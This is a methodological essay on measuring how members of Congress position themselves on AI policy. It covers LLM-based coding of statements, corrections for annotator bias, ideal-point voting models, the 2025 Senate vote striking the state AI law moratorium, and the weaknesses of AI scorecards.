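The two coders should work without seeing each other's labels or the model's. If AI risk is rare, they will agree most of the time just by answering "none". Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label 7 percent of 500 statements as being about loss of control, and they disagree on 10 statements, or 2 percent. If they had applied the label at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 13 percent (2 × 0.07 × 0.93). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.13, or about 0.85, even though the coders agree on 98 percent of the statements. Krippendorff regards 0.8 as satisfactory and anything below 0.67 as poor.

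When the coders disagree, they should work out which rule was unclear, rewrite it and label a fresh sample. Testing the model on the same statements that shaped the codebook would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Hand labels also contain mistakes. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) compares how well a model and a trained human coder find references to political actors in speeches. In Hungary, the model found about 39 percent more references per speech than the coder, and the check found no false ones. A person should therefore recheck each disagreement before counting it as the model's error, ideally without knowing which label came from the model.

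### From the observed share to the true share

Two numbers describe the model's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of false cases that it rejects. The share of statements that the model flags combines its correct finds and its false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

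true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 10 percent of a party's statements as being about loss of control.

true share = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%

Out of 1,000 statements, about 67 concern loss of control, and the model flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the other 933. Nearly half of the statements it flags are therefore wrong, even though it correctly rejects 95 percent of the statements that don't concern loss of control.

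When the subject is rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the analyst measured the specificity of 0.95 on 300 negative examples, the real figure could plausibly lie between about 0.925 and 0.975, which puts the true share between 3.4 and 9.7 percent. The formula can also give a negative share. A model with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5 percent of statements if none were about loss of control, so an observed share of 4 percent means the analyst has misjudged the specificity or had an unlucky sample. In either case, the data cannot distinguish the true share from zero.

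Chueri and Törnberg faced an extreme version of this problem, because speeches on AI and work made up less than 1 percent of all speeches even in 2026. At 1 percent, a model with a specificity of 0.98 would produce about two false hits for every true one. The researchers reduced the problem by searching for likely speeches in each language and having the model code only the results.

*Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) uses a language model to sort speeches from 28 European parliaments into policy topics, and the model agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. But recognizing that a speech is about health care is easier than judging whether a request would bind anyone.

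### When the errors differ by party

The formula works for comparing parties only if the analyst knows the model's error rates for each party. Suppose both parties devote 10 percent of their AI statements to loss of control, but the codebook's examples all came from Democratic press releases. The model then misses many Republican statements that describe the same fear in other words.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
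|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Share the model flags | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Corrected with each party's own error rates | 10% | 10% |

The raw labels show a gap of nearly 6 points between the parties when there is none, and correcting both parties' figures with the average error rates widens it to 8 points. An analyst who validates the labels on a sample that mixes the parties and reports one accuracy figure could therefore make the comparison worse by correcting it.

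A model can also code the same statement differently depending on the speaker's party. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that language models associate senators' names with their ideological leanings. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested how party labels affect coding. They gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with no party named and then with each of four party labels. With the Green label, the models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive than with no label. With the label of the far-right Freedom Party, they were 17.2 points more likely to code it as negative. In the original experiment with human coders, only the Green and Freedom Party labels affected the coding, but the labels of the two center parties also affected the models' coding.

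The same thing happens with the names of individual politicians. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, how positive each sentence was about the person. The models gave more positive ratings to politicians of the left and center than to those of the right and far right, and the larger models showed stronger biases. A better model may therefore make fewer ordinary mistakes but still rely more on reputation, because it has more information about more members.

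Knowing who is speaking can legitimately help a coder interpret a statement. "Sensible guardrails" may mean something different from Ted Cruz than from Mark Warner, and a staffer would take that into account. But an analyst who codes statements to find out what Cruz wants learns nothing from a label based on his reputation. A forecaster whose estimate already includes his past record would count that record twice by adding the label.

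### Testing with the names removed

To find out how much the model relies on names, an analyst can label a sample several times:

- as published;
- again as published, to see how much the labels vary by chance;
- with names, parties, states and social media handles replaced by placeholders;
- with the name of a well-known member of the other party in place of the speaker's.

If labels change much more often when the names change than between the two identical runs, the model is using the speakers' reputations. The analyst should then code the full collection with placeholders in place of names. The swap works only on sentences that would make sense from either speaker, and Elbouanani and colleagues chose their sentences accordingly. They also tried replacing real names with plausible fictional ones, which reduced but did not eliminate the inconsistency.

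Removing names does not always hide the speaker. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) replaced names, parties and campaign hashtags with placeholders in 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. A keyword check still found 46 percent of the posts implausible under at least one leader's name, often because they were written on behalf of the government or attacked it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can reliably tell people's political side even from online posts that are not explicitly about politics. If a model's labels stay the same without names, it may be ignoring the speaker, or it may have recognized the speaker from the text.

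Yeste and colleagues also tested whether the model recognized the leaders by asking it 20 times about each one and about three invented names. It recognized every leader and none of the invented names. An analyst can run the same test on all 535 members of Congress, then compare the model's errors on members it recognizes with its errors on members it does not. If the model codes Josh Hawley's statements as being about loss of control more readily than similar statements by an obscure first-term representative, part of Hawley's apparent attention to the subject comes from the model rather than from his statements.

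### Repairing the comparison with hand labels

A more general repair does not require the analyst to know why the model makes mistakes. It needs a random sample of hand-labeled texts from each group in the comparison. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published one version in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

estimate = model's share over all texts + (human share − model's share, both over the hand-labeled sample)

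Suppose the model flags loss of control in 7.8 percent of 2,000 Republican statements. The analyst draws 200 of them at random, and human coders find it in 20 (10 percent), while the model flags 15 (7.5 percent). Adding the 2.5-point gap to the model's 7.8 percent gives an estimate of 10.3 percent. If the model missed 8 true cases and raised 3 false alarms in the sample, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 hand labels alone. The hand labels remove the model's bias, and using the model's labels as well makes the estimate somewhat more precise.

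Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each text, so that an analyst can use the corrected labels in a regression. Egami and colleagues introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In simplified form:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of choosing the text for hand labeling

The last term applies only to hand-labeled texts. In the example, the probability that a text is hand-labeled is 200/2,000, or 0.1. A statement that the model missed and the coders caught therefore counts as 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, because it represents itself and about nine similar misses that nobody checked. The average of the corrected labels is again 10.3 percent.

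The method works even if the model is badly biased, provided that the analyst knows each text's probability of being selected for hand-labeling and that none is zero. Hand-labeling only the statements the model flagged would break this rule, because the statements it missed would have no chance of selection. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 labeling tasks and found low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method corrects totals and comparisons, but it cannot show whether a particular statement is labeled correctly. It also assumes that the hand labels are correct, a problem that *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses.

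### How prompt and model choice change conclusions

An analyst has to pick one prompt out of many reasonable ones. Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

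The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The error rate could be as low as 5 percent for spotting jokes, but it was above 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing, which are closer to coding statements about AI.

Researchers could usually get the answer they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Following general advice about prompts, such as giving more detail or including examples, explained less than 1 percent of the explainable variation in errors, so no style of prompt reliably protects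 against wrong conclusions.

These figures probably overstate the risk for someone using a current model, since more capable models made fewer errors and the strongest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. The error rate approached 70 percent where the human labels gave a result near the usual threshold for significance, and another set of human labels might have changed some of those conclusions too. But errors remained common far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, its size was within 10 percent of the true figure only 2.7 percent of the time.

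Baumann and colleagues also found that analysts using 100 random hand labels and no model would have reported a nonexistent difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning also sharply reduced false findings, but it missed more real differences. With 1,000 hand labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20 percent. For a narrow question, such as whether Republican senators mentioned loss of control more in September than in March, it may be better to read a few hundred statements than to build a system for labeling all of them.

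For larger jobs, analysts should choose several prompts and at least two models in advance, run every combination and publish the full range. Suppose six runs put the Republican share between 6 and 11 percent and the Democratic share between 9 and 12. The analyst can say that the subject is minor for both parties, but not which talks about it more. Publishing only the run with the widest gap would lead to a worse forecast.

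### Studies that code AI bills

*When AI Meets AI*, Heonuk Ha's article in the journal *AI and Society*, analyzes AI bills without using a language model. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), in *Making AI policy*, Ha explained that the study covers 204 bills from 2021 to 2024, about 70 percent of them sponsored by Democrats. A topic model sorted summaries of 50 to 100 words into five themes, and a list of positive and negative words was used to score their tone. Democratic bills scored more positive than Republican ones, and House bills more positive than Senate ones.

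This result does not establish that Democrats are more relaxed about AI, since the NOTUS count of June 2026 found them to be the more critical party. Opinions may have shifted between the two studies, which also measured different things. A bill's summary can use positive words such as "improve" and "support" even when the bill imposes strict duties. Ha acknowledged that summaries can leave out important details and that word lists miss context. None of the five themes in Ha's study was catastrophic risk, so the study cannot show how many of the bills dealt with it. It also cannot show how many would have imposed obligations on companies.

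Hand coding can also fail to separate what a bill says from what it requires. In the same interview, Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, in which human readers classified a bill as consumer protection if its text or summary mentioned safeguarding the public or equal opportunity. Democrats were more interested in passing these bills, while the other AI bills showed no clear party pattern. But a bill could qualify through its findings alone, so the result is better evidence of what legislators wanted to be seen protecting than of what they were willing to require.

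Language models can blur distinctions when they score whole proposals. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, rated AI policies on five goals, including safety, national security and civil rights. They found that general-purpose commercial models understated contrasts that were clearer in the scores from their own model, which was calibrated to detailed scoring rules. Asking a model yes-or-no questions about single clauses is probably more reliable than asking it how strongly a bill emphasizes safety, and a person can check the answers.

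The choice of texts matters as much as the labels. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analyzed 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. It used a database in which human annotators record the risks, harms and policy tools in each text. Most of the laws and provisions came from annual defense authorization acts and applied to national security. An analyst who coded only stand-alone AI bills, however accurately, would have missed most of what Congress enacted on AI.

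## What votes on AI can and cannot show

Political scientists have built most of their measures of legislators on roll-call votes, because every member answers the same question and the clerk records each answer as a yes or no. Press releases, by contrast, have to be labeled before analysts can count them, and labels contain errors. Members of Congress have cast few recorded votes on AI, however. In the best-known one, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws, and analysts can learn almost nothing from it about the 99 who voted the same way.

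### The standard voting model

The usual model places each legislator at a point on a line, the ideal point, and treats each vote as a cut somewhere along that line. The probability that a legislator votes yes is:

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the legislator's ideal point, by convention negative on the left and positive on the right. β measures how sharply the vote divides members, and α measures how hard the proposal is to support. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(2) is about 98 percent and Φ(−2) is about 2 percent.

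Suppose a vote has β = 2 and α = 1. The cut is at α/β, or 0.5, and a senator at that point is equally likely to vote either way. A senator at 1.5 has a 98 percent chance of voting yes, and one at −0.5 has a 2 percent chance. A proposal that the left supports has a negative β. If β is 0, all senators are equally likely to vote yes, so the vote doesn't help locate any of them.

A computer estimates the ideal points, α's and β's by searching for the values that make the actual votes most probable, so a member's ideal point mainly summarizes whom the member votes with. It measures the member's position but not how strongly the member holds it, because a senator who would give up a committee seat to pass an AI bill and one who mildly prefers the bill both cast one yes vote.

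Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, fitted a close variant of this model to House votes from 2009–2010, and it classified 98 percent of them correctly. Accuracy was much lower for a few members, including Ron Paul, a libertarian-leaning Texas Republican who opposed military involvement abroad (80 percent), and Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat who supported gun rights (83 percent). The model could only place each man somewhere along a single line, so it could not represent his disagreements with his party on particular subjects.

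Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal share a bill, so AI policy may produce many more members who are hard to place on a single line. The two ends of the line could also vote together against the middle. For example, a mild testing bill might lose both senators who want no rules and senators who want much stricter ones. The model would then estimate a β close to 0 and treat the vote as uninformative, although senators at both ends had strong views.

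### How much a lopsided vote reveals

Information theory gives a simple ceiling on what a vote can reveal. If a share p of members vote yes, the average information in each member's vote, in bits, is at most:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Result in a chamber of 100 | Most information per member |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 bit |
| 75–25 | 0.81 bits |
| 90–10 | 0.47 bits |
| 99–1 | 0.08 bits |

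A 99–1 Senate vote provides about 8 bits of information in total, 6.6 of them from the single no vote. An even split provides 100 bits.

These are upper limits because the analyst usually already knows something about the members. If a 50–50 vote follows party lines exactly, an analyst who knows each senator's party learns nothing new about individual senators. A 75–25 vote that splits both parties would be far more useful.

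The voting model leads to the same conclusion. On a lopsided vote with β = 0.5 and α = −2.5, a senator at 1 votes yes with probability 99.9 percent and a senator at −1 with probability 97.7 percent, so a yes is 1.02 times as likely from the first senator as from the second. On a closely divided vote with β = 2 and α = 0, it is 43 times as likely. NOMINATE, the most widely used set of ideal points for Congress, leaves out votes in which fewer than 2.5 percent of members were on the losing side, so it omits the Senate's best-known vote on AI.

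### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214. A clause on two of its more than one thousand pages barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. A no from her would have defeated the bill that day, though party leaders would probably have dropped the clause to keep her vote.

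Greene's admission is better evidence of her position than her recorded vote, because it embarrassed her. It also shows that analysts can't assume members have read what they vote for.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee made compliance with the ban a condition for receiving federal money, because the rules for budget bills exclude provisions with no budgetary effect. States that enforced AI laws would have risked losing funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reported that large technology companies had pushed for the ban. Many governors and state attorneys general opposed it. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter against the House clause from 260 state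 lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the senators who opposed the moratorium. She worried about its effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy, and Tennessee had its own law on AI-generated deepfakes. Just before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that it would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. But the exemption would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said that almost any state rule could fail this test.

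The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, and joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed outside interests. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Early on July 1, during an all-night series of amendment votes, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it and only Thom Tillis voting against.

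### What the 99 were voting for

Markey and Cantwell, who had both sponsored the amendment, immediately claimed the vote as a victory and interpreted it as Senate support for regulating AI. Markey said it had "sent a clear message that Congress will not sell out our kids". In the Senate Commerce Committee release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that Congress couldn't "just run over good state consumer protection laws".

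If the 99 senators who voted yes had considered regulating AI a priority, at least some of the leaders among them should have spent floor time on it afterward. Fourteen months later, Congress left for the midterm campaign without having passed laws to regulate the technology, as Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) noted. The delay is fairly strong evidence that the 99 yes votes did not measure priority, though it is not strong evidence against any one senator, because most of them don't control the schedule.

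A second interpretation, that senators were defending states' rights, fits only some of the evidence. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that some Republican critics made that argument, alongside others about deepfakes and jobs. But a senator who opposed the moratorium on that principle should also oppose later federal bills that override state laws, and several senators made clear that they would accept an override on better terms. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws until Congress had passed replacement federal laws, such as a children's online safety act. In September 2026 Cruz was still insisting that a federal standard deal with the patchwork of state laws, and the Senate draft that Stan described would have combined an override with a duty of care on AI companies.

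The third interpretation is that many senators joined a side that had already won. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, so the amendment needed only four Republicans to reach 51 votes, and 52 Republicans voted for it. Once Blackburn and a few others had defected, the remaining 48 Republican votes did not affect the outcome, and a senator who liked the moratorium could avoid a hostile advertisement at home by voting to strike it. Cruz is the clearest case, since he had written the Senate version of the moratorium.

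For a typical Republican, an analyst might put the chance of a yes vote at 99 percent if the senator opposed overriding state AI laws and 95 percent if the senator favored it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, so a yes vote is very weak evidence of opposition. Republicans who opposed the clause before the compromise collapsed gave much better evidence, because they took a side when doing so could still hurt their standing with party leaders.

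Tillis's vote is more informative than anyone else's, but it also has two possible explanations. He opposed the whole budget bill, so he may have wanted to keep an unpopular clause in it, as a bill's opponents do when they support a killer amendment. Or he may have thought the moratorium was good policy. The second explanation looks more likely, because he had just announced his retirement and was still saying in 2026 that regulation should start with the industry.

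A vote on the compromise would have been far more revealing, since it would probably have split the Republicans. Still, Blackburn was willing for a day to accept five years of preemption in return for exemptions, which suggests that she cared more about particular state laws than about the general right of states to regulate AI.

The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that a majority of the Senate would not ban state AI laws for years without setting federal rules in their place. This helps forecasters judge what can pass. Supporters of preemption tried again within months, and anyone estimating their chances had good reason to ask whether the new text included federal duties.

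### How the questions reach the floor

Ideal-point models take the list of votes as given, but someone chose that list. If the choice depended on how members would vote, the sample is biased.

The most careful work on this problem concerns the European Parliament, where for many years members settled most questions without recording names. Researchers had concluded from the recorded votes that the Parliament's party groups, rather than national delegations, dominated voting. Carrubba et al. (2004) collected data on the unrecorded votes and argued that the evidence for this conclusion was dubious. In *Off the Record*, Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2006) point out that theories of why politicians request recorded votes predict that those votes will be biased on the features scholars study most, such as party unity. In one such theory, a formal model in *Legislative Voting Behavior, Seen and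 Unseen* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hug, 2008), party leaders request recorded votes to enforce discipline. Leaders have to make votes public to see who disobeys, and members then obey more often than they would in an unrecorded vote.

Later evidence suggests the bias may be small. In 2009 the Parliament began recording every final vote on legislation, whether or not a group asked for it. *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?* compares final votes with votes on amendments and other votes, before and after the change. If groups had been requesting recorded votes selectively, party unity on final votes should have shifted once recording became automatic. The study found no large differences for the main groups.

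That result is reassuring only about questions that members voted on. In Congress, the more serious selection happens earlier, when leaders decide whether to hold a vote at all, and a rule about recording votes cannot correct for it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that during the September 2026 warnings, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson didn't postpone it, so no roll call shows which members would have voted for safeguards.

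Majority leaders also have a reason to avoid AI votes, because they generally try to keep questions that divide their own party off the floor, and AI divides both parties. This makes the votes an analyst would most like to have, those that split parties, less likely to happen. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally favored heavier regulation but that members were "all over the map" even within their own parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one such split, between Democrats willing to compromise on a bipartisan bill and those who wanted sweeping rules.

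The selection of votes is about to change. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. If Republican leaders had held votes mainly on how far to limit state laws, and Democratic leaders held them mainly on how strictly to test models, a Republican who opposed both the limits and the testing would seem to move right between the two Congresses without having changed their mind. The new leaders' own views also matter, because they may decide which AI questions get a vote. Amram gives Chuck Schumer a B for his statements on catastrophic risk and an A to Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging him for Senate majority leader.

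### Packages, party pressure and procedure

A vote on a package doesn't show what a legislator thinks of each provision in it. Nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill in May 2025, when it included the AI moratorium, and again in July, when it didn't. Those votes don't show whether they supported the moratorium, opposed it or knew about it. Every House Democrat who voted in May voted no, including Lori Trahan, but that didn't mean she rejected preemption. A year later, her draft with Jay Obernolte included a three-year override of state law. Encode, which opposes broad preemption, had joined a petition campaign asking her not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws.

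Interest groups have scored the budget bill as a vote on quite different subjects. McKinnon (2026) reports in *Heritage Action Scorecard Reveals Which Lawmakers Are Fighting for Conservative Values* that Heritage Action, a conservative group, counted a yes as a vote for the conservative agenda. *A Scorecard for the 119th Congress on Social Security, Medicare* (2026), from the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, counts it as a vote on programs for older Americans. Both interpretations are reasonable, so the vote can't establish what any one member thought about either subject.

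A vote for a large bill also may not show what a member thinks of its smaller AI provisions. In January 2026 the House passed a spending package that supported AI research and standards among many other things, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A member may have voted for it to keep laboratories open or to avoid a government shutdown.

Party pressure affects the votes that remain. *The Trump Scorecard* (Koronowski 2025), from the progressive group Center for American Progress Action, reports that 89 percent of congressional Republicans sided with President Trump on every vote the group counted. An analyst can't tell from such a record which members agree with the president and which are afraid of him. The figure also depends on which votes the group counted. Cruz said that Trump supported the five-year version of the moratorium, and 52 Republican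 senators, about 19 percent of the party's members of Congress, then voted to have no moratorium at all. If the group had scored that as a vote against the president, the figure could not have been higher than 81 percent.

Party pressure also varies with the type of vote. Parties expect loyalty on procedural votes, such as whether to end debate or on what terms to consider a bill, even from members who will be free to vote as they like on the bill itself. Gerrish and Blei found that procedural votes divided the parties more sharply than votes on substance. Five of the ten House measures on which their adjusted model improved most were resolutions to adjourn or recess. If House Democrats had forced a vote in September 2026 on delaying the recess for AI safeguards, members would very likely have split by party, and the roll call would have been weak evidence of who wanted the safeguards.

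A legislator may also vote no on a procedural motion because they want a stronger bill. Senate Democrats who blocked the House-passed data center bill that month called it too weak. Coding their opposition as a vote against protecting consumers from energy costs reverses their position. Analysts should look for the same member's final vote on the same text, and use the procedural vote only when the two differ. A senator who votes against ending debate on a bill and then votes for the bill has probably put party loyalty or bargaining ahead of the policy.

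### Models that use the text as well as the votes

An ordinary ideal-point model treats a vote on AI and a vote on farm subsidies alike. Gerrish and Blei's adjusted model uses a bill's text to estimate which issues it concerns, and lets each member's position shift by issue:

P(yes) = σ((x + z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + …)a + b)

The shares θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the proportions of the bill's text devoted to each issue, and they add up to 1. The adjustments z₁, z₂ and so on measure how far the member moves left or right on each issue. The terms a and b correspond to β and −α, and σ is the logistic function, which has nearly the same shape as Φ. If a member at 1 has only one adjustment, −1.5 on technology, the model places the member at −0.5 on a bill entirely about technology and at 0.25 on a bill half about it.

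The adjustments can greatly improve predictions on a single vote. On a 2010 resolution honoring AmeriCorps, a national service program, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted one got one wrong. But that was among the ten bills the adjustments helped most. Over 12 years of votes, the gain on votes not used to fit the model was very small. In the House of 2009–2010, the typical probability the model gave to a member's actual vote rose from 92.6 to 92.7 percent, and in the Senate from 83.4 to 83.5 percent. The gain was real, since shuffling the issue labels among the bills made the predictions worse. For most votes, though, the member's place on the single line was enough to predict the vote.

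In an earlier paper, *The Ideal Point Topic Model*, Gerrish and Blei predict votes on a bill before anyone has voted on it, which is more useful for forecasting. Their model estimates the bill's a and b from its words. They tested it on 4,915 bills and resolutions from 1995 to 2009, hiding a sixth of them from the model in each test.

| Method | Share of unseen votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
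| Assume that everyone votes yes | 78% |
| Ordinary regression on the bill's words | 81% |
| Ideal point topic model | 88% |

The model therefore avoided almost half of the errors a forecaster would make by always guessing yes. It covered only votes on final passage, so it would have left out the moratorium amendment. It learns from past bills with similar wording, and Congress has never voted on a bill to test or license frontier models. The model would have to predict such a vote from bills on other technology or commerce, where the coalitions may be different.

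Lauderdale and Clark's *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes* gives each voter a separate position on every issue. A voter's position on a particular vote is the average of these, weighted by each issue's share of the text. If a senator is at −1 on AI regulation and at 1 on federal power, the senator's position on a bill that is 70 percent about AI regulation and 30 percent about federal power is −0.4.

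They tested the method on 4,321 Supreme Court decisions in which the justices disagreed. They compared models using a score based on predictive accuracy, with a penalty for complexity, rather than the percentage of votes predicted correctly. The score improved as they added issues, up to about 25, and a model based on the opinions' words did better than one based on expert labels with the same number of issues. They warn that with too many issues there are too few votes on each to learn much. Their final version had 24 issues, or about 180 decisions per issue.

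The method assumes that everyone voting on a text gives its issues the same relative weight, and the moratorium vote breaks that assumption. Blackburn's vote seems to have been about protecting children and musicians, some Republicans' votes about federal power, and Cruz's a response to the moratorium's expected defeat. An amendment that strikes a section may also contain little more than the section's number, so the analyst has to give the program the text of the section instead. If the program gets the whole budget bill, it will classify the vote as one about taxes and Medicaid.

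Legislators speak about AI far more often than they vote on it, so a model that learns from both speeches and votes might do better. *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text* presents such a model, Sparse Factor Analysis, which assumes that a member's words and votes reflect the same underlying preferences. That assumption is doubtful when members say one thing and do another, and analysts of AI policy often want to find out whether they do.

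### Too few votes for an AI scale

In 2025 and 2026, Congress probably held fewer than ten recorded floor votes in which AI policy was the main question. The clearest in the Senate was the moratorium vote. One in the House was the 409–2 vote for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, which gives at most 0.04 bits of information per member. Through the end of September 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on a bill to regulate frontier models. Adding spending packages, defense bills and energy votes makes the list longer, but most of those votes have the same problems as the budget bill.

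Sorting the 100 senators into four equal groups takes 2 bits of information per senator, or 200 in total. The moratorium vote provides about 8 bits, most of them about Tillis, who was leaving the Senate. Gerrish and Blei had recorded votes on 810 House bills from 2009–2010 alone, covering 74 issues, and still gained little by adding the issues to their model.

A program will still produce AI scores from this data, and they may look convincing. Gerrish and Blei's model assumes that adjustments are usually close to 0 unless there is voting evidence to the contrary, which is sensible when votes are plentiful. With almost no AI votes, nearly every senator's adjustment would stay near 0, so their "AI position" would be almost the same as their general ideal point. It would look as if opinion on AI follows the usual left-right divide, but that pattern would come from the model's starting assumption.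 Judging such a scale requires knowing how many AI votes went into it and how wide the margin of error is for each member.

Committee votes could help a little, since a markup can include several amendments on AI alone. But they cover only the members of one committee, whom party leaders placed there, and the chair chooses the text being marked up.

### What AI scorecards choose to count

A scorecard turns a few votes or other acts into a grade for each legislator. After the moratorium fight, Demand Progress, an advocacy group, announced that it had run a campaign with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track votes on the issue and mobilize constituents. That was a sensible tactic before the vote, when a public record could frighten waverers. A scorecard based on the final roll call would have been nearly worthless:

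| Senator | Part in the moratorium fight | Score for voting to strike it |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Wrote the Senate version | 100 |
| John Thune | Led the Senate majority that brought the bill to the floor | 100 |
| Marsha Blackburn | Agreed to a compromise, then sponsored the amendment | 100 |
| Ed Markey | Cosponsored the amendment | 100 |
| Thom Tillis | Opposed the whole budget bill | 0 |

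Groups often avoid this problem by choosing close votes, but the political scientist James Snyder showed in 1992 that close votes make legislators look more extreme than they are. Close votes tend to have cuts near the middle of the line, so members at 0.5 and 2 both vote with a conservative group nearly every time and score close to 100. The scorecard then shows two opposing camps even if members are spread evenly along the line.

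Because there are so few AI votes, most AI scorecards also use other evidence. OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* describes grades for all senators based on votes, sponsorships, committee actions and public statements. The grades measure agreement with five AI principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. In OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians*, Thune and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, both score 100 percent, while Jeff Merkley scores 90 and Elizabeth Warren 85. The site reports 60 percent confidence in Thune's score and 72 percent in Warren's.

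One likely reason for a result like this is that a perfect score is easier to get with a short record. Suppose one senator has three scored acts, all favorable, and another has 20, of which 17 are favorable. Their scores are 100 and 85 percent. To pull scores from short records toward the middle, an analyst can add two imaginary favorable acts and two imaginary unfavorable ones to every senator's record. The scores then become 71 and 79 percent, and the order reverses. Grades are therefore a poor basis for ranking senators when readers can't see the number of acts behind them.

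A single grade can also hide disagreements about which part of AI policy matters. *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes Newsweek's September 2026 scorecard, which combines votes, sponsorships and statements. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, where higher scores mean more enthusiasm for building data centers. On national security the averages were much closer, at 4.4 and 3.9. A member worried about both China and loss of control could get almost any grade, depending on the weight of each category.

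Scorecards also change the behavior they measure. Heritage Action tells members that they can raise their scores by cosponsoring bills it has designated. Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, so a rising score may show only that a member's staff followed this advice. If an AI group did the same, the bills it chose would gain cosponsors quickly, and cosponsorships that came just after it published its list would be weaker evidence of members' priorities.

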